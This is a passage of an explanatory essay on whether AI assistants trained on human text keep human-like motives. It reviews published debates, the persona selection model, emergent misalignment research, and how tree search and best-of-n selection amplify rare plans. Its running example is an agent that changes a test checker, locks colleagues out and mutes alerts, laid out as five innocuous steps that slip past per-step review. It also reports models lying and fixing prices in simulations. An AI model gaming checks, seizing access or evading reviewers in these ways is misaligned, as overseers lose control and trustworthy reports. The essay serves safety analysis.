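Developers train every commercial assistant well beyond imitation. The hope that these assistants will act like people therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that later training leaves human-typical choices intact. Some researchers expect this premise to hold, and some think developers can use the same training to teach good motives directly.

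### Whether values are easy to teach

Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose took one of the most confident positions. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) put the risk that future AI causes human extinction at about 1%.

Pope and Belrose argue that developers have much more control over a neural network than parents and teachers have over a child's brain. Parents and teachers can influence the brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers can calculate how each weight in a network contributes to a behaviour and change that weight directly. They can also reset the network and repeat an experiment under identical conditions. Pope and Belrose argue that if a network were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent (the method that adjusts the weights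 during training) would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.

Pope and Belrose also argue that a society's basic values can't be very complicated, because almost everyone in it understands them and children learn them within a few years. They infer that an AI will learn morality before it becomes capable of great harm, and will then want to help its developers keep it moral. Each generation of controllable AI could also help control the next.

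This argument depends on a strong form of the fourth premise, because later training must be able to instil good motives as well as preserve them. It also depends on something like the third premise, because the values in human data must affect what the system does. But it doesn't depend on whether the network works by heuristics or by search, since Pope and Belrose would also accept a planner with good values.

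Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, replies that “AI is easy to control” confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. He says nobody disputed that a capable AI would know. He compares such an AI to humans, who understand how genes spread and still invented birth control. Successfully breeding squirrels to reproduce, he argues, would tell us little about what they would do if they became clever enough to invent contraception.

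Pope replied in the comments on Soares's post that this misses the point, because he and Belrose had claimed that human values are easy for a network to connect to its decisions, as well as easy to represent. On this view, an AI that becomes steadily more capable would be aligned before it could destroy civilisation. Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution, because he thinks what happened to humans depended on details of evolution that machine learning doesn't share.

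Pope's claim about the order of learning is more interesting than the one Soares attacked, but ordinary training results can't easily confirm it. Suppose one software agent leaves the checker alone because it respects its colleagues' control over their code, and another leaves it alone because it expects them to notice any tampering. If somebody reviews every change during training, both agents debug honestly and get the same reward, so gradient descent is unlikely to turn the second agent into the first. Yudkowsky has similarly argued, in more general terms, that training can correct a false belief because it leads to bad predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in every case the training covers.

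Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, expects that even if controlling AI is technically easy, some people will build systems that badly want something to happen, because they hope to make money, win a war or just see what the system does. He also thinks Pope and Belrose's essay applies only to AI trained much as language models are now. If a system keeps learning as it works, the way a brain does, experiments on it could go out of date as soon as it learns something new. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so the claim that training would remove a secret murder plot does not hold for every kind of learning.

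Belrose denied that the essay depends on language models. In her view, its arguments hold wherever developers can adjust a system's internals directly, and developers can include continued learning in their experiments. For today's assistants, though, Byrnes's concession matters more. He finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible if powerful AI continues to be trained like current language models, but he also finds many pessimistic accounts plausible and leaves that debate to others.

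The plan to have each generation control the next needs very high reliability. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing its values on, and failures were independent and permanent, the values would survive 20 generations 82% of the time and 50 generations 61% of the time. Developers might improve these odds by noticing and repairing failures. But critics point out that some kinds of control are weaker, such as monitoring an untrustworthy system closely enough to get useful work from it. That may be safe for one generation, but it doesn't produce a successor that anyone can trust.

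### Minds without a single goal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more modest claim in one passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he argues against people who think that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. Even so, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes the essay as a warning about AI's imminent risks.

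Their reasoning is that power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks people have mistaken this vague argument about incentives for proof. Its proponents assume that a model is "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal and pursues it by working out the consequences of its actions. He says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, and points to their work on introspection and personas.

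Amodei's argument depends on the third and fourth premises and a version of the second, since a model that chose every action by its predicted score would behave much as the pessimists expect. He concludes only that dangerous power-seeking isn't inevitable, and he describes ways it could still arise. He is right not to conclude more, because psychologically complex people can still seek power dangerously, as Napoleon did.

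Some critics reply that power is useful regardless of what the agents seeking it are like inside, as in markets and computer security. They expect any AI strong enough for the most ambitious tasks to exploit this, and they add that if one developer builds a system that doesn't, another can build a stronger one that does.

A defender of Amodei's view gives the example of a programming agent. It may recognise that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing a program, and still just write the program. Training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. Some people likewise can't find a flaw in an argument for a drastic plan but still aren't moved by it.

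People evidently use both kinds of thinking. Nobody could have reached the Moon by habit, but experts in established fields mostly recognise the right move without comparing the consequences of every option. The defender's account seems right for an agent repairing a test suite, which engineers have done many thousands of times. It is less convincing for an agent that has to win an open-ended contest against other capable agents, where familiar methods may lose. Another developer might build something more ruthless, which is a good reason to worry about the world, but it doesn't show that the first developer's assistant will change its motives.

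### How training could pick out a character

Amodei's remark about personas refers to a more detailed theory from his own company. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including janus, who called such models simulators.

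The process starts with training a model to predict text. In one of the researchers' examples, a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to track what each of them believes and wants, and it has David write a lukewarm reference. Predicting text by and about millions of people requires modeling many such characters, including fictional ones and machines.

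Developers can then turn the base model into a rudimentary assistant without changing its weights. They give it a transcript in which a user talks to a helpful assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next line because that is the likely continuation.

In later training, developers reward some of the Assistant's replies and discourage others. According to Marks and colleagues, each rewarded reply also acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like, so the model becomes more inclined to portray the sort of character who would reply that way, including in unrelated conversations.

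An invented example shows how far this could spread. Suppose the model treats the Assistant as 95% likely to be a careful engineer and 5% likely to be a cheat. A careful engineer would change the checker without being asked 1% of the time, and a cheat 50% of the time. If training rewards one such change, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a cheat to

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%.

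Now suppose that the user had asked for the checker to be changed, and that a careful engineer would agree 90% of the time and a cheat 95%. The same edit would leave the probability of a cheat at about 5%. (Real training changes the weights gradually, so one example would have a much smaller effect. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence is against treating later training purely as an update of this kind.)

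Experiments have produced the same pattern. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Although insecure code has little to do with world domination, someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious. When other researchers changed the training requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear, even though the code was essentially the same.

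Wang and colleagues (2025) then examined the internal activity of versions of GPT-4o that had gone wrong in this way. One pattern of activity had become stronger, and adjusting it could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. This is strong evidence that training had strengthened a villainous persona the model could already portray.

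The helpful Assistant seems to have similar origins. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional people. They also found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, could move a model away from its usual position along this direction and make it behave less like the Assistant. So even if later training selects a good character, a long interaction may weaken it.

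Assistants' everyday behaviour is more ambiguous evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own laptop. But according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company trains Claude to talk conversationally and respond warmly, so some of the resemblance to people is deliberate. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example because it sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and plays worse when it does. Training on results is unlikely to teach that, whereas a character based on people might well panic.

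This theory requires the third and fourth premises, and the part of the first about character, because the Assistant's traits have to come mainly from text. It does not require the second, since a simulated person can make plans. The theory concludes that assistants will have recognisably human traits, and Marks and colleagues include ambition, paranoia and resentment among the traits that could make assistants dangerous.

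Some of the characters a model can play aren't human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. Tice and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that this would work. More descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining text led to a better-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of malign AI led to a worse one.

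A human-like character can still treat others badly. In a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Many businesspeople have done both, so this falls short of an extreme strategy. We would expect this behaviour if the instruction to maximise profits had led the model to act like a ruthless businessman.

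### Whether something other than the character makes the choices

Even a good Assistant is reassuring only if it controls what the system does. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. In what they call the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. In the opposite view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant when that serves them. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask.

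The monster represents Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training produces alien drives beneath human-like behaviour. Soares illustrates the claim with a thought experiment in which developers have a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts in a great many situations and train an AI to think the same way. The AI might copy his habits of thought perfectly and then apply them to its own position. It would notice that it thinks far faster than any human and that strange creatures are trying to use it for their own ends. Before helping them, it would ask what it really wanted. It would then use von Neumann's way of thinking to act on whatever motives training had given it.

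This is a gap in the argument from human data, because how someone reasons doesn't determine their goals. But Soares assumes that the AI has other, underlying motives that it would discover by reflecting. The persona theory offers a reason to doubt that. Training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. A pretrained network can already portray agents with all kinds of goals, and developers mostly reward responses that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give. Adjusting one of those agents is probably easier than developing a new one from scratch.

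Evidence from inside networks gives some support to the view that trained assistants keep human-like motives. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that less than 1% of the features they studied were specific to the model that had received later training. However, features learned from human text may also be the easiest for researchers to recognise. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is. Such a search would probably miss an alien drive.

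An experiment by these researchers shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is tossing a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will get a simple probability problem about dice, and if tails, it will have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the base model mostly treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the network writes. Under either explanation, the preference that spread was a human-like aversion to poisoning people.

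A third possibility casts more doubt on the premise about heuristics. Suppose developers train an assistant to keep users talking for as long as possible. The network could learn a simple rule for switching between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then be searching for ways to keep users online, even though none of the characters was trying to do so. A network trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could likewise switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. This would mislead the user without any character lying, so a test for dishonest characters might not detect the problem. Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism would probably be crude and its effective goal easy to guess from the training.

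Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory will continue to hold. Reinforcement learning can create a capable agent with no human character behind it, as it did with AlphaZero, and much more training on outcomes would give language models more opportunity to become agents of that kind. Jobs that no human character fits well, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensor readings, might have the same effect. Marks and colleagues say the theory did not seem to become less useful to them during 2025, when developers greatly expanded later training. They base this on their experience working with these models and did not measure it.

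### Goals and plans in plain language

A language agent is built around a language model and stores its goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we can predict the behavior of agents designed this way in everyday terms, so they argue that building them lowers the risk of existential catastrophe.

With this design, nobody has to turn "make the test suite pass by morning" into a formula and risk the omissions Russell warned about, because the model can infer from its training text what an engineer would mean. A reviewer can also read the agent's plan and stop the agent if the plan includes locking colleagues out until eight o'clock.

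But this works only if the third and fourth premises are true. The model has to interpret the sentence as a decent engineer would, and later training must not have taught it that a pass is all that counts. The written plan also has to match what the agent will do. A model's account of its own reasoning isn't always accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers in another way. An explicit command such as "lock the others out" is harder to hide, because the agent has to write it before the scaffold can run it.

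How much language agents reduce the overall risk also depends on whether they replace more dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world run on other kinds of agents has a 10% risk of catastrophe and a world run on language agents has a 2% risk. If there is an 80% chance that developers choose language agents, the overall risk is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

That is a reduction of almost two thirds. But if developers build both kinds and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, which leaves a risk of 11.8%. In that case, language agents would make the world slightly more dangerous, unless they also helped people defend against the other kind. A safe way to build AI protects us only to the extent that people choose it over the alternatives, which is close to Byrnes's objection to Pope and Belrose.

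### Safe motives that are not human-like

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that an AI's motives can be safe without being human-like, provided that the AI isn't a long-term optimizer and reliably rejects rogue actions.

An agent might, for instance, care about tidy code in a way that no engineer does. If it has no aims beyond the current job, it has little use for power that would be useful only years later. If it also consistently refuses to escape or deceive its developers, its odd preference may never hurt anyone. On this view, training could produce alien drives, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, without leading to the disaster they predict. Carlsmith's argument doesn't strictly depend on any of the four premises, although human data might be one good way to teach an AI which actions count as rogue.

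The refusals have to be very reliable, because even rare lapses add up over many copies, as with the 10,000 copies of one engineer. Developers also can't safely test an agent by giving it a real opportunity to go rogue. Soares expects a capable AI to find ways to tell whether a chance to escape is real or simulated, and doubts that our first theory of how it will respond to a real one would be correct. Anyone who relies on human-like motives faces the same problem.

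Having only short-term aims doesn't rule out extreme strategies either. The agent that locks its colleagues out until eight o'clock aims only to have the test suite passing by then, and it may return control right afterwards. To prevent this, it would have to refuse small seizures of control during ordinary overnight work, as well as attempts to escape or take over the world.

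## How do chain of thought, tree search and scaffolds turn heuristics into a planner?

The main objection to the fourth premise doesn't require a model's motives to change. Suppose a model contains only human-like heuristics, some that suggest a next step and others that assess whether a step looks promising. A program can repeatedly call the model to propose several steps and rate them, then continue from the best. Together, the program and the model generate candidate plans, estimate where they lead and choose among them by score. This is search over outcomes, even if no single forward pass performs such a search.

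### Thinking on paper

Chain of thought is the simplest of these loops. A language model writes a token, adds it to the text and then reads the longer text to write the next one, so everything it writes becomes part of the input to its heuristics.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Few people see at once how to do this with 4, 9, 10 and 13. But someone who writes "10 − 4 = 6" is left with an easier problem, making 24 from 6, 9 and 13. After writing "13 − 9 = 4", she only has to notice that 6 × 4 is 24. Each step only requires recognising something familiar. Writing down steps helps a model in the same way, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiment with branching paths.

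A single chain of thought follows one path, so it is not yet a search. A model that starts with "4 + 9 = 13" has 10, 13 and 13 left, and no combination of these makes 24. It then has to detect the dead end, go back and try something else. It can do all of this in the text it generates if it has learned to.

### Search written out as text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to search from examples. They used Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with (74 + 24) − (36 + 44).

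Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 simple search programs that explored options in different orders and used different rules of thumb to rate them. One rule gave a better rating to positions where the remaining numbers added up to something close to the target. The programs attempted 500,000 problems and recorded every move as text, including the dead ends. Only 57% of the attempts reached the target. They trained a small network from scratch on these records, and another only on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems.

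The network trained on searches solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the one trained on perfect solutions. Seeing mistakes and recoveries apparently helped more than seeing nearly twice as many right answers. The first network did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but its job was harder because it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two errors per attempt.

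Gandhi and colleagues then trained the networks on outcomes. In one version, they trained the network on its own attempts that had reached the target. Accuracy on new problems rose by only 5 or 6 percentage points, but the improved networks also solved about 36% of a set of problems on which the programs had failed when generating the data, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs could solve. The 4% is small, and the programs that generated the training data were weak. Still, it shows that a system that imitates a way of searching can reach results that appear nowhere in its data, whereas one that copies finished plans tends to produce similar plans.

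Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, measured how much the early steps matter. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three operations. A similar network solved 73% of its training problems when given the correct first operation and 92% when given the first two. Reliable advice about a single step is therefore very valuable, and a good judge could provide it.

None of these networks learned to search from people, but a language model could pick up search habits from human text, because people also check their work and abandon bad ideas. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) later studied four such habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The paper gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement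 learning on Countdown. Both started out poor at the game, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four habits much more often than Llama.

To test whether the habits explained the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed the habits, then fine-tuned Llama on those solutions. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Meaningless placeholder text of the same length did not help, so length alone did not explain the improvement.

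When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, but the model set subgoals and worked backwards less often. Trial and error works well in Countdown, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

The result partly supports the first premise. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents and found that backtracking and checking are rare even in mathematical web text, probably because people publish the proof and discard the failed attempts. Yet after further pretraining on web text rich in the four habits, Llama improved as much as Qwen did. The components of search can therefore come from human writing. But training on outcomes then turned them into an effective search procedure, which counts against the second and fourth premises.

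During training, Qwen also stopped explaining why it rejected an attempt, which matters for people who hope to read a model's plans. At first, it would write that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it just wrote out one combination after another until it found the right one.

### One tree search in plain steps

A developer can also put the loop outside the model. Tree of Thoughts, a program by Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, calls the same model in two roles, as a proposer of steps and as a judge of them. In the Game of 24, the search goes like this:

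1. Start with the four numbers.
2. Ask the model for possible next operations, and work out which numbers each would leave.
3. For each result, ask the model how likely it is that the remaining numbers can make 24. Ask three times and combine the ratings.
4. Keep the five results with the best ratings and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the results kept, until each has only one number left.
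6. Return a sequence of operations that ended in 24.

With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles. With the tree, it solved 74%.

Part of the gain comes from using the model more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that the program visited about 70 positions per puzzle and called the model four times for each position, or about 280 times per puzzle. But repeated attempts without a judge helped much less. When Yao and colleagues drew 100 separate chains of thought for each puzzle, at least one was right for only 49% of the puzzles. If every puzzle had offered a 4% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would have solved 98% of them. The chains must therefore have had almost no chance on about half the puzzles. In every 100 puzzles, the tree search solved at least 25 that all the chains missed.

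An ordinary program could solve the puzzle in an instant by checking every possible expression. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the total at nearly 13,000 for four numbers. The language-model method is interesting because the model can also propose and rate steps in tasks where no program could list the options, such as repairing a company's code.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, divides its effort more selectively. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as exploring and simulating candidate paths over and over to find those that perform well. Each trial follows a promising path, extends it, estimates how things would turn out from there and updates the average result of every step along the way. In AlphaZero's version, the program next tries the step with the highest value of

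Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the step's average result so far, and P is the probability the network gives the step before any search. N is the number of trials from the current position, n is the number of those that took this step, and the constant c sets how readily the program explores.

With a language model as the network, P reflects its human-like habits and Q reflects the results of trials, so we can calculate how long habit delays the search. Suppose the overnight software agent gives honest debugging a probability of 0.95 and changing the checker 0.05. Suppose also that their chances of a reported pass, as measured in trials, are 0.60 and 0.97, and that Q is 0 for an untried step. The program first tries changing the checker after 180 tries of honest debugging if c = 1, and after 46 if c = 3. If it finally picks the step with the best average, that one trial is enough for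 it to choose changing the checker.

Habit therefore delays the discovery, and prevents it if the search stops early enough. For agents, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists 20 to 50 simulated runs and a high value of the constant, which is about where the search in this invented example makes the discovery. The survey also describes using tree search to train the model on what the search found. This raises P for whatever worked, so the next search starts from a model that is already more inclined to do it.

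### Why rare plans can consist of common steps

If a plan needs ten steps and the model proposes the right step with probability 0.4 each time, it will write out the whole plan correctly with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about once in 9,500 attempts. With fifty attempts, it has about a 0.5% chance of finding the plan.

If the model proposes five options for each step, and a judge picks the right one whenever it is among them, the chance of getting a given step right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%. The chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.922¹⁰, or 44.5%. This takes 50 one-step proposals, whereas 50 whole plans contain 500 steps.

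| Method | Chance of finding the plan |
|---|---|
| One whole plan | 0.01% |
| Fifty whole plans | 0.5% |
| Five proposals per step, judge picks at random | 0.01% |
| Five proposals per step, judge recognises the right one 90% of the time | 16% |
| Five proposals per step, judge always recognises the right one | 44.5% |

All of the improvement comes from the judge's choices, so the extra proposals don't help if it picks at random. The example also overstates how well a judge would do in a long project, where nobody can reliably tell at step two whether that step will help at step ten.

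The search is much less likely to find the plan if even one step is outlandish. If the model proposed one of the ten steps only once in 1,000 tries, and the judge were still perfect, the search would find the plan in about one in 400 runs instead of nearly one in two. Searching step by step makes unusual combinations of ordinary steps easy to reach, but it helps comparatively little in finding a step that hardly anyone would think of. This partly supports the optimistic view for bizarre schemes, but not for schemes that consist of routine office work.

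### Scaffolds with memory, tools and several agents

Scaffolds can divide planning into much smaller parts. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes the Modular Agentic Planner, which uses separate model calls to break up the task, propose actions, check for errors, predict the state that an action would lead to, evaluate that state and coordinate the other calls. A tree search then selects the actions. Researchers have had little success finding outcome prediction and evaluation inside language models, but this scaffold gives each its own module.

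The planner's designers modelled its parts on the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, and psychologists use similar search procedures to describe how people plan. So using search does not by itself make a system alien. A person wording an awkward email may draft several versions, imagine how the recipient would take each and send the best. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that does the same for its user by simulating the audience's reactions to the messages it generates. But a person usually gives up after three or four drafts, whereas a scaffold could compare thousands. The choice of which reaction to score also matters, because the message most likely to comfort a colleague may be very different from the one most likely to get her to sign something.

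Memory and tools also strengthen the loop. Without memory, a model often repeats the same mistakes across separate attempts, but a scaffold can record what failed and include it in the next attempt. Tools can replace the model's guesses about outcomes with actual results. For example, the scaffold can run the tests instead of asking the model whether a change will fix them. This makes the agent more reliable and removes a point where a human-like opinion would have influenced the choice.

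Such systems still add a lot to strong models. *AI co-mathematician* (May 2026) describes a system in which several agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on mathematical problems. It reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 19%. The system solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, entered the problems itself, without the developers seeing them.

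The report attributes the gain to tools, parallel lines of investigation and compulsory rounds of review. It doesn't separate their contributions, and the full system presumably used far more computation than the model alone. Success on these problems is also weak evidence about extreme strategies, because reaching the right number by a surprising route does no harm. The result does show that how a 2026 model performs alone is a poor guide to what it can do inside a scaffold.

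### Whether a human-like judge would stop the plan

Defenders of the fourth premise can reasonably reply that the judge in most of these systems is also a language model, often the same one, with the same human-like heuristics. If the proposer suggests locking colleagues out of their code, the judge should rate this as badly as an engineer would, and the search will drop it. With such a judge, a tree search might even behave more conventionally than a single attempt, because the judge checks every step.

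There is some evidence that a language model's heuristics can steer a tree search away from unusual options. When Yao and colleagues tried Tree of Thoughts on small crosswords, the language model judging partial solutions sometimes rejected correct answers because the words were rare. Pruning those answers lowered the system's score.

But that lost score also gives developers a reason to change the judge. When a program can check the result, for example by running a test suite, it usually costs less to run than a model judge and doesn't penalize solutions for being odd.

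The judge's prompt matters as much as its character. In the Game of 24, the judge is prompted only to assess whether the remaining numbers can make 24. Similarly, if an honest engineer were asked only whether changing the checker would make the test suite report a pass, she would truthfully say yes. Her decency would affect her answer only if the question also let her say whether the change was acceptable.

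Suppose, then, that the prompt does leave room, and asks of every proposed step, "Is this sensible?" The overnight agent might arrive at the following plan:

1. In the tests, replace a slow payment service with a stand-in that always gives the same reply.
2. Do the same for the component whose tests are failing.
3. Freeze all changes to the tests until the morning run.
4. Restrict write access to the tests to the agent's own account.
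5. Mute the overnight alerts from the test system.

Engineers do each of these things for good reasons. Stand-ins make tests faster, freezes prevent surprises before a release, and muting alerts keeps people from being woken at night. Together, the five steps produce a test suite that passes however broken the failing component is, that colleagues can't change, and that sends them no alerts. This is the extreme strategy described at the start, but none of the steps would look strange in a work log.

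| Question to the judge | Honest debugging | The five-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| Is this step sensible? (each step alone) | Yes | Probably yes, five times |
| Is this plan sensible? (all the steps together) | Yes | Probably no |
| Does the suite report a pass? | Only if the repair works | Yes |

Dividing the work among several agents makes the case in the first row more likely. An agent asked to restrict access to a folder sees a routine administrative task, and may not know about the other four steps. To catch the plan, a judge has to see every step and the reason for it.

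Reviewing whole plans is feasible and might take only one more model call per plan. Review works best if a refusal ends the search, but tree search treats a refusal like any other dead end, so the program backs up, changes a step and submits the new version. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one bad plan in 100, and its mistakes are independent, at least one of 50 bad variations will get through 39% of the time. Developers can prevent this by having the scaffold stop and call a person after the first refusal, but the search then loses some of the persistence that made it useful.

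So the reply is right about some scaffolds. Human-like parts can form a fairly human-like whole if the judge sees the complete plan, is prompted to consider more than the result, and can refuse with finality. But developers choose whether to design a scaffold this way, and one who cares mainly about the success rate will be tempted to leave out each of these conditions.

A reasoning model proposes, checks and backtracks within one chain of thought, so nobody writes a prompt telling it how to judge its steps. Training on outcomes strengthens whatever kind of checking tends to come before a correct answer. In the number game Countdown, Qwen learned to check whether a total was too high. If the same kind of training rewards only passing a test suite, it doesn't reward the model for checking whether a step is fair to the people who own the code.

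## How far can selection push a human-like model towards rare plans?

A scaffold, a reviewer or a training algorithm can choose only among the plans a model proposes. A model that imitates people well should rarely propose a plan that people almost never choose. How much protection this gives depends on how rare the plan is and how strongly the system selects.

Suppose the software agent's model proposes each complete plan as often as engineers would choose it. One plan in 10,000 changes the checker and locks colleagues out until morning, and this plan gets the highest score. We can use these invented numbers to calculate the effect of selection.

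### What it costs to reach a rare plan

In best-of-n, a program draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. If the extreme plan scores highest, the program keeps it whenever it appears at least once. For a plan that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each draw, the chance of at least one appearance, by the pass@k formula, is 1% with 100 draws and 63% with 10,000.

KL divergence is a more general measure of selection. If p(y) is the probability of an output y under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the optimized system, then

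KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)].

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the outputs the new system produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A system that always chose the extreme plan would make that plan 10,000 times more likely than before, so its divergence would be ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

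Researchers commonly gave the divergence for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that this formula is only an upper limit. For example, if a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, best-of-n can move it at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when each output is so unlikely that draws hardly ever repeat. For 10,000 draws, it gives 8.2 nats.

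Part of this divergence comes from best-of-n favouring good plans over mediocre ones when none of the samples contains the extreme plan. An optimizer that changed only the frequency of the extreme plan would need less divergence to make that plan equally common.

| Chance of the extreme plan | Draws needed | KL of best-of-n, at most | Smallest KL that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.04 nats |
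| 9.5% | 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.6 nats |
| 63% | 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 5.2 nats |
| 100% | no number is enough | – | 9.2 nats |

The first row shows a weakness of KL divergence as a safety measure. KL divergence is an average, so a system can make a rare plan 100 times more likely while diverging from the original model by only 0.04 nats.

Developers often control the divergence with a KL penalty. The training algorithm then maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence. The ideal solution gives each output a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(score/β). Suppose every ordinary plan scores 0.60 and the extreme plan scores 0.999. A fairly small reduction in the penalty, from β = 0.1 to β = 0.04, then raises the probability that the system chooses the extreme plan from about 0.5% to 68%.

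The divergence needed to make a plan certain grows slowly as the plan gets rarer. A one-in-a-million plan needs 13.8 nats, only 4.6 more than a one-in-10,000 plan. But best-of-n needs a hundred times as many draws to have the same chance of finding it. Reinforcement learning is also limited by rarity, because it can strengthen only what the model already produces. A million attempts will include a one-in-10,000 plan about 100 times but will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-trillion plan. Human-like habits therefore give real protection against bizarre plans, unless a stepwise search can assemble them from ordinary parts.

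Few developers would draw 10,000 plans for one task. Beirami and colleagues find very good trade-offs between quality and divergence with fewer than 1,000 draws. But agents do many tasks, and a company that used best-of-100 on a job like this every night for a year would have a 97% chance of at least one lockout.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better result

Selection is dangerous in this example because the score leaves out something the company cares about. Researchers call such a score a proxy, and they call it over-optimization when a system keeps raising the proxy after the true result has stopped improving.

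This is hard to study with human judges because measuring the effect takes so many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimized a language model against those proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. For best-of-n, the results fit a curve of the form αd − βd², where d is that square root and α and β are constants unrelated to the penalty above. On such a curve, the improvement is gone once the divergence reaches four times the value at which the gold score peaks.

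In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to worsen it. A KL penalty can keep a model from moving too far, but adding one brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence.

Better proxies help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* already noted, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), that larger proxy models and more training data can reduce the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

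σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

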